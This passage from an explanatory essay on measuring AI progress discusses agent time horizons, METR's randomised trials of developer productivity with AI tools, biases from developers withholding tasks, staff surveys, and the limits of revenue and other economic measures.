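| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents barely improved at 80%, which agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth between June and October, but their horizon at 50% grew almost as fast as benchmark trends would suggest. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, that is a doubling time of 3.7 months.

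The two horizons grew at such different rates because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Agents may fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect because they place some long tasks among the short ones. Either problem shortens the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. The 80% figures are only rough, because the calculation uses just two success rates per month and extrapolates to lengths far below those of the tasks measured. Even so, the evidence that agents are still unreliable on short real tasks is stronger than the evidence that their progress on real work is slow.

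An autonomous success rate also doesn't measure how much help the agents provide. An agent that does seven hours of an eight-hour task before it needs a hint counts as a failure, though it may have saved someone most of a day. So does an agent that produces a plausible but wrong result, which may waste more time than it saves. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

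### The worker without AI

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

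Randomising by task gives each developer their own reference level, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the result. But the developers were experts working on large projects they knew well, where an AI system could help least. They may also have used AI to make their work more pleasant rather than faster, since reviewing code can be less tiring than writing it.

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February 2026, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI made the developers faster.

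METR believed the real savings were probably larger, because the study had trouble finding work that people would do without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse.

When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the measured benefit is smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 40% but doesn't affect the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that benefit, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 13%. If the developer withholds all of them, the measured saving is zero. As AI improves, developers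 have more reason to withhold tasks, so the measured effect could stay flat or even shrink while the real effect grows.

The reference worker also changes. A developer who has used AI every day for a year may have lost some practice at working without it, and may be working on code that AI wrote. Testing such a developer without AI measures how much they lose when it is taken away now, which may be more than they gained when it was introduced a year earlier. Some people also run several agents at once, so the hours they record for one task overlap with those for another.

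Surveys can avoid the refusal problem by asking people what they would give up to keep AI. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would trade for three months of access to the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents did as well as a team of ten, each would produce 1.67 times as much. In a separate poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical and come from people whose company sells the agents. They are also less reliable than a trial, because developers in the 2025 study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

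A better design would randomise access to something people are willing to give up, such as the newest model, while letting everyone keep last year's. That would measure the benefit of one year of AI progress, and researchers could add up the results over several years. The sum would be reliable only if the studies tested similar workers and tasks each year.

### Economic measures and their limits

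Given these problems, there is a good case that economic measures are the least bad overall summary of AI progress. A doubling of unemployment clearly has consequences for people, whereas a score of 300 on the ECI has no obvious consequence for anyone. The amount that customers will pay for a better model measures how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Most accounts of how AI might transform the world also include large economic changes. If those changes don't appear, that is evidence against these accounts, however high the benchmark scores are.

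Money is also a ratio scale, so twice the revenue has a clear meaning. But its link to progress can be indirect, as OpenAI's internal figures show. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 by mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 is the price of two eight-hour days of human work. The increase doesn't mean that the agents became four times as capable in about two months, because researchers ran more of them at once and the figures use OpenAI's public prices, which the company doesn't charge itself.

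Competition can make revenue fall while AI becomes more useful. Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work at $10 each, then a rival forces the price down to $4 and they buy 200 units. Revenue drops from $1,000 to $800, although customers get twice as much work done. Economists try to correct for falling prices with price indices, but these require someone to decide how much better a new model is than the old one, which is the problem economic measures were supposed to avoid.

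Spending also contributes to AI progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Revenue can also rise because investors subsidise low prices, or because AI companies and their suppliers buy from one another.

Economic effects can also arrive long after the capability that makes them possible. The models of mid-2025 may already have been good enough to change how programmers work, but that change still required better products and new habits. An improvement would appear in revenue or employment data only once companies adopted it, which could be a year or more after it appeared in benchmark results. Economic data are therefore better for checking whether AI has had the predicted effects than for detecting new capabilities.
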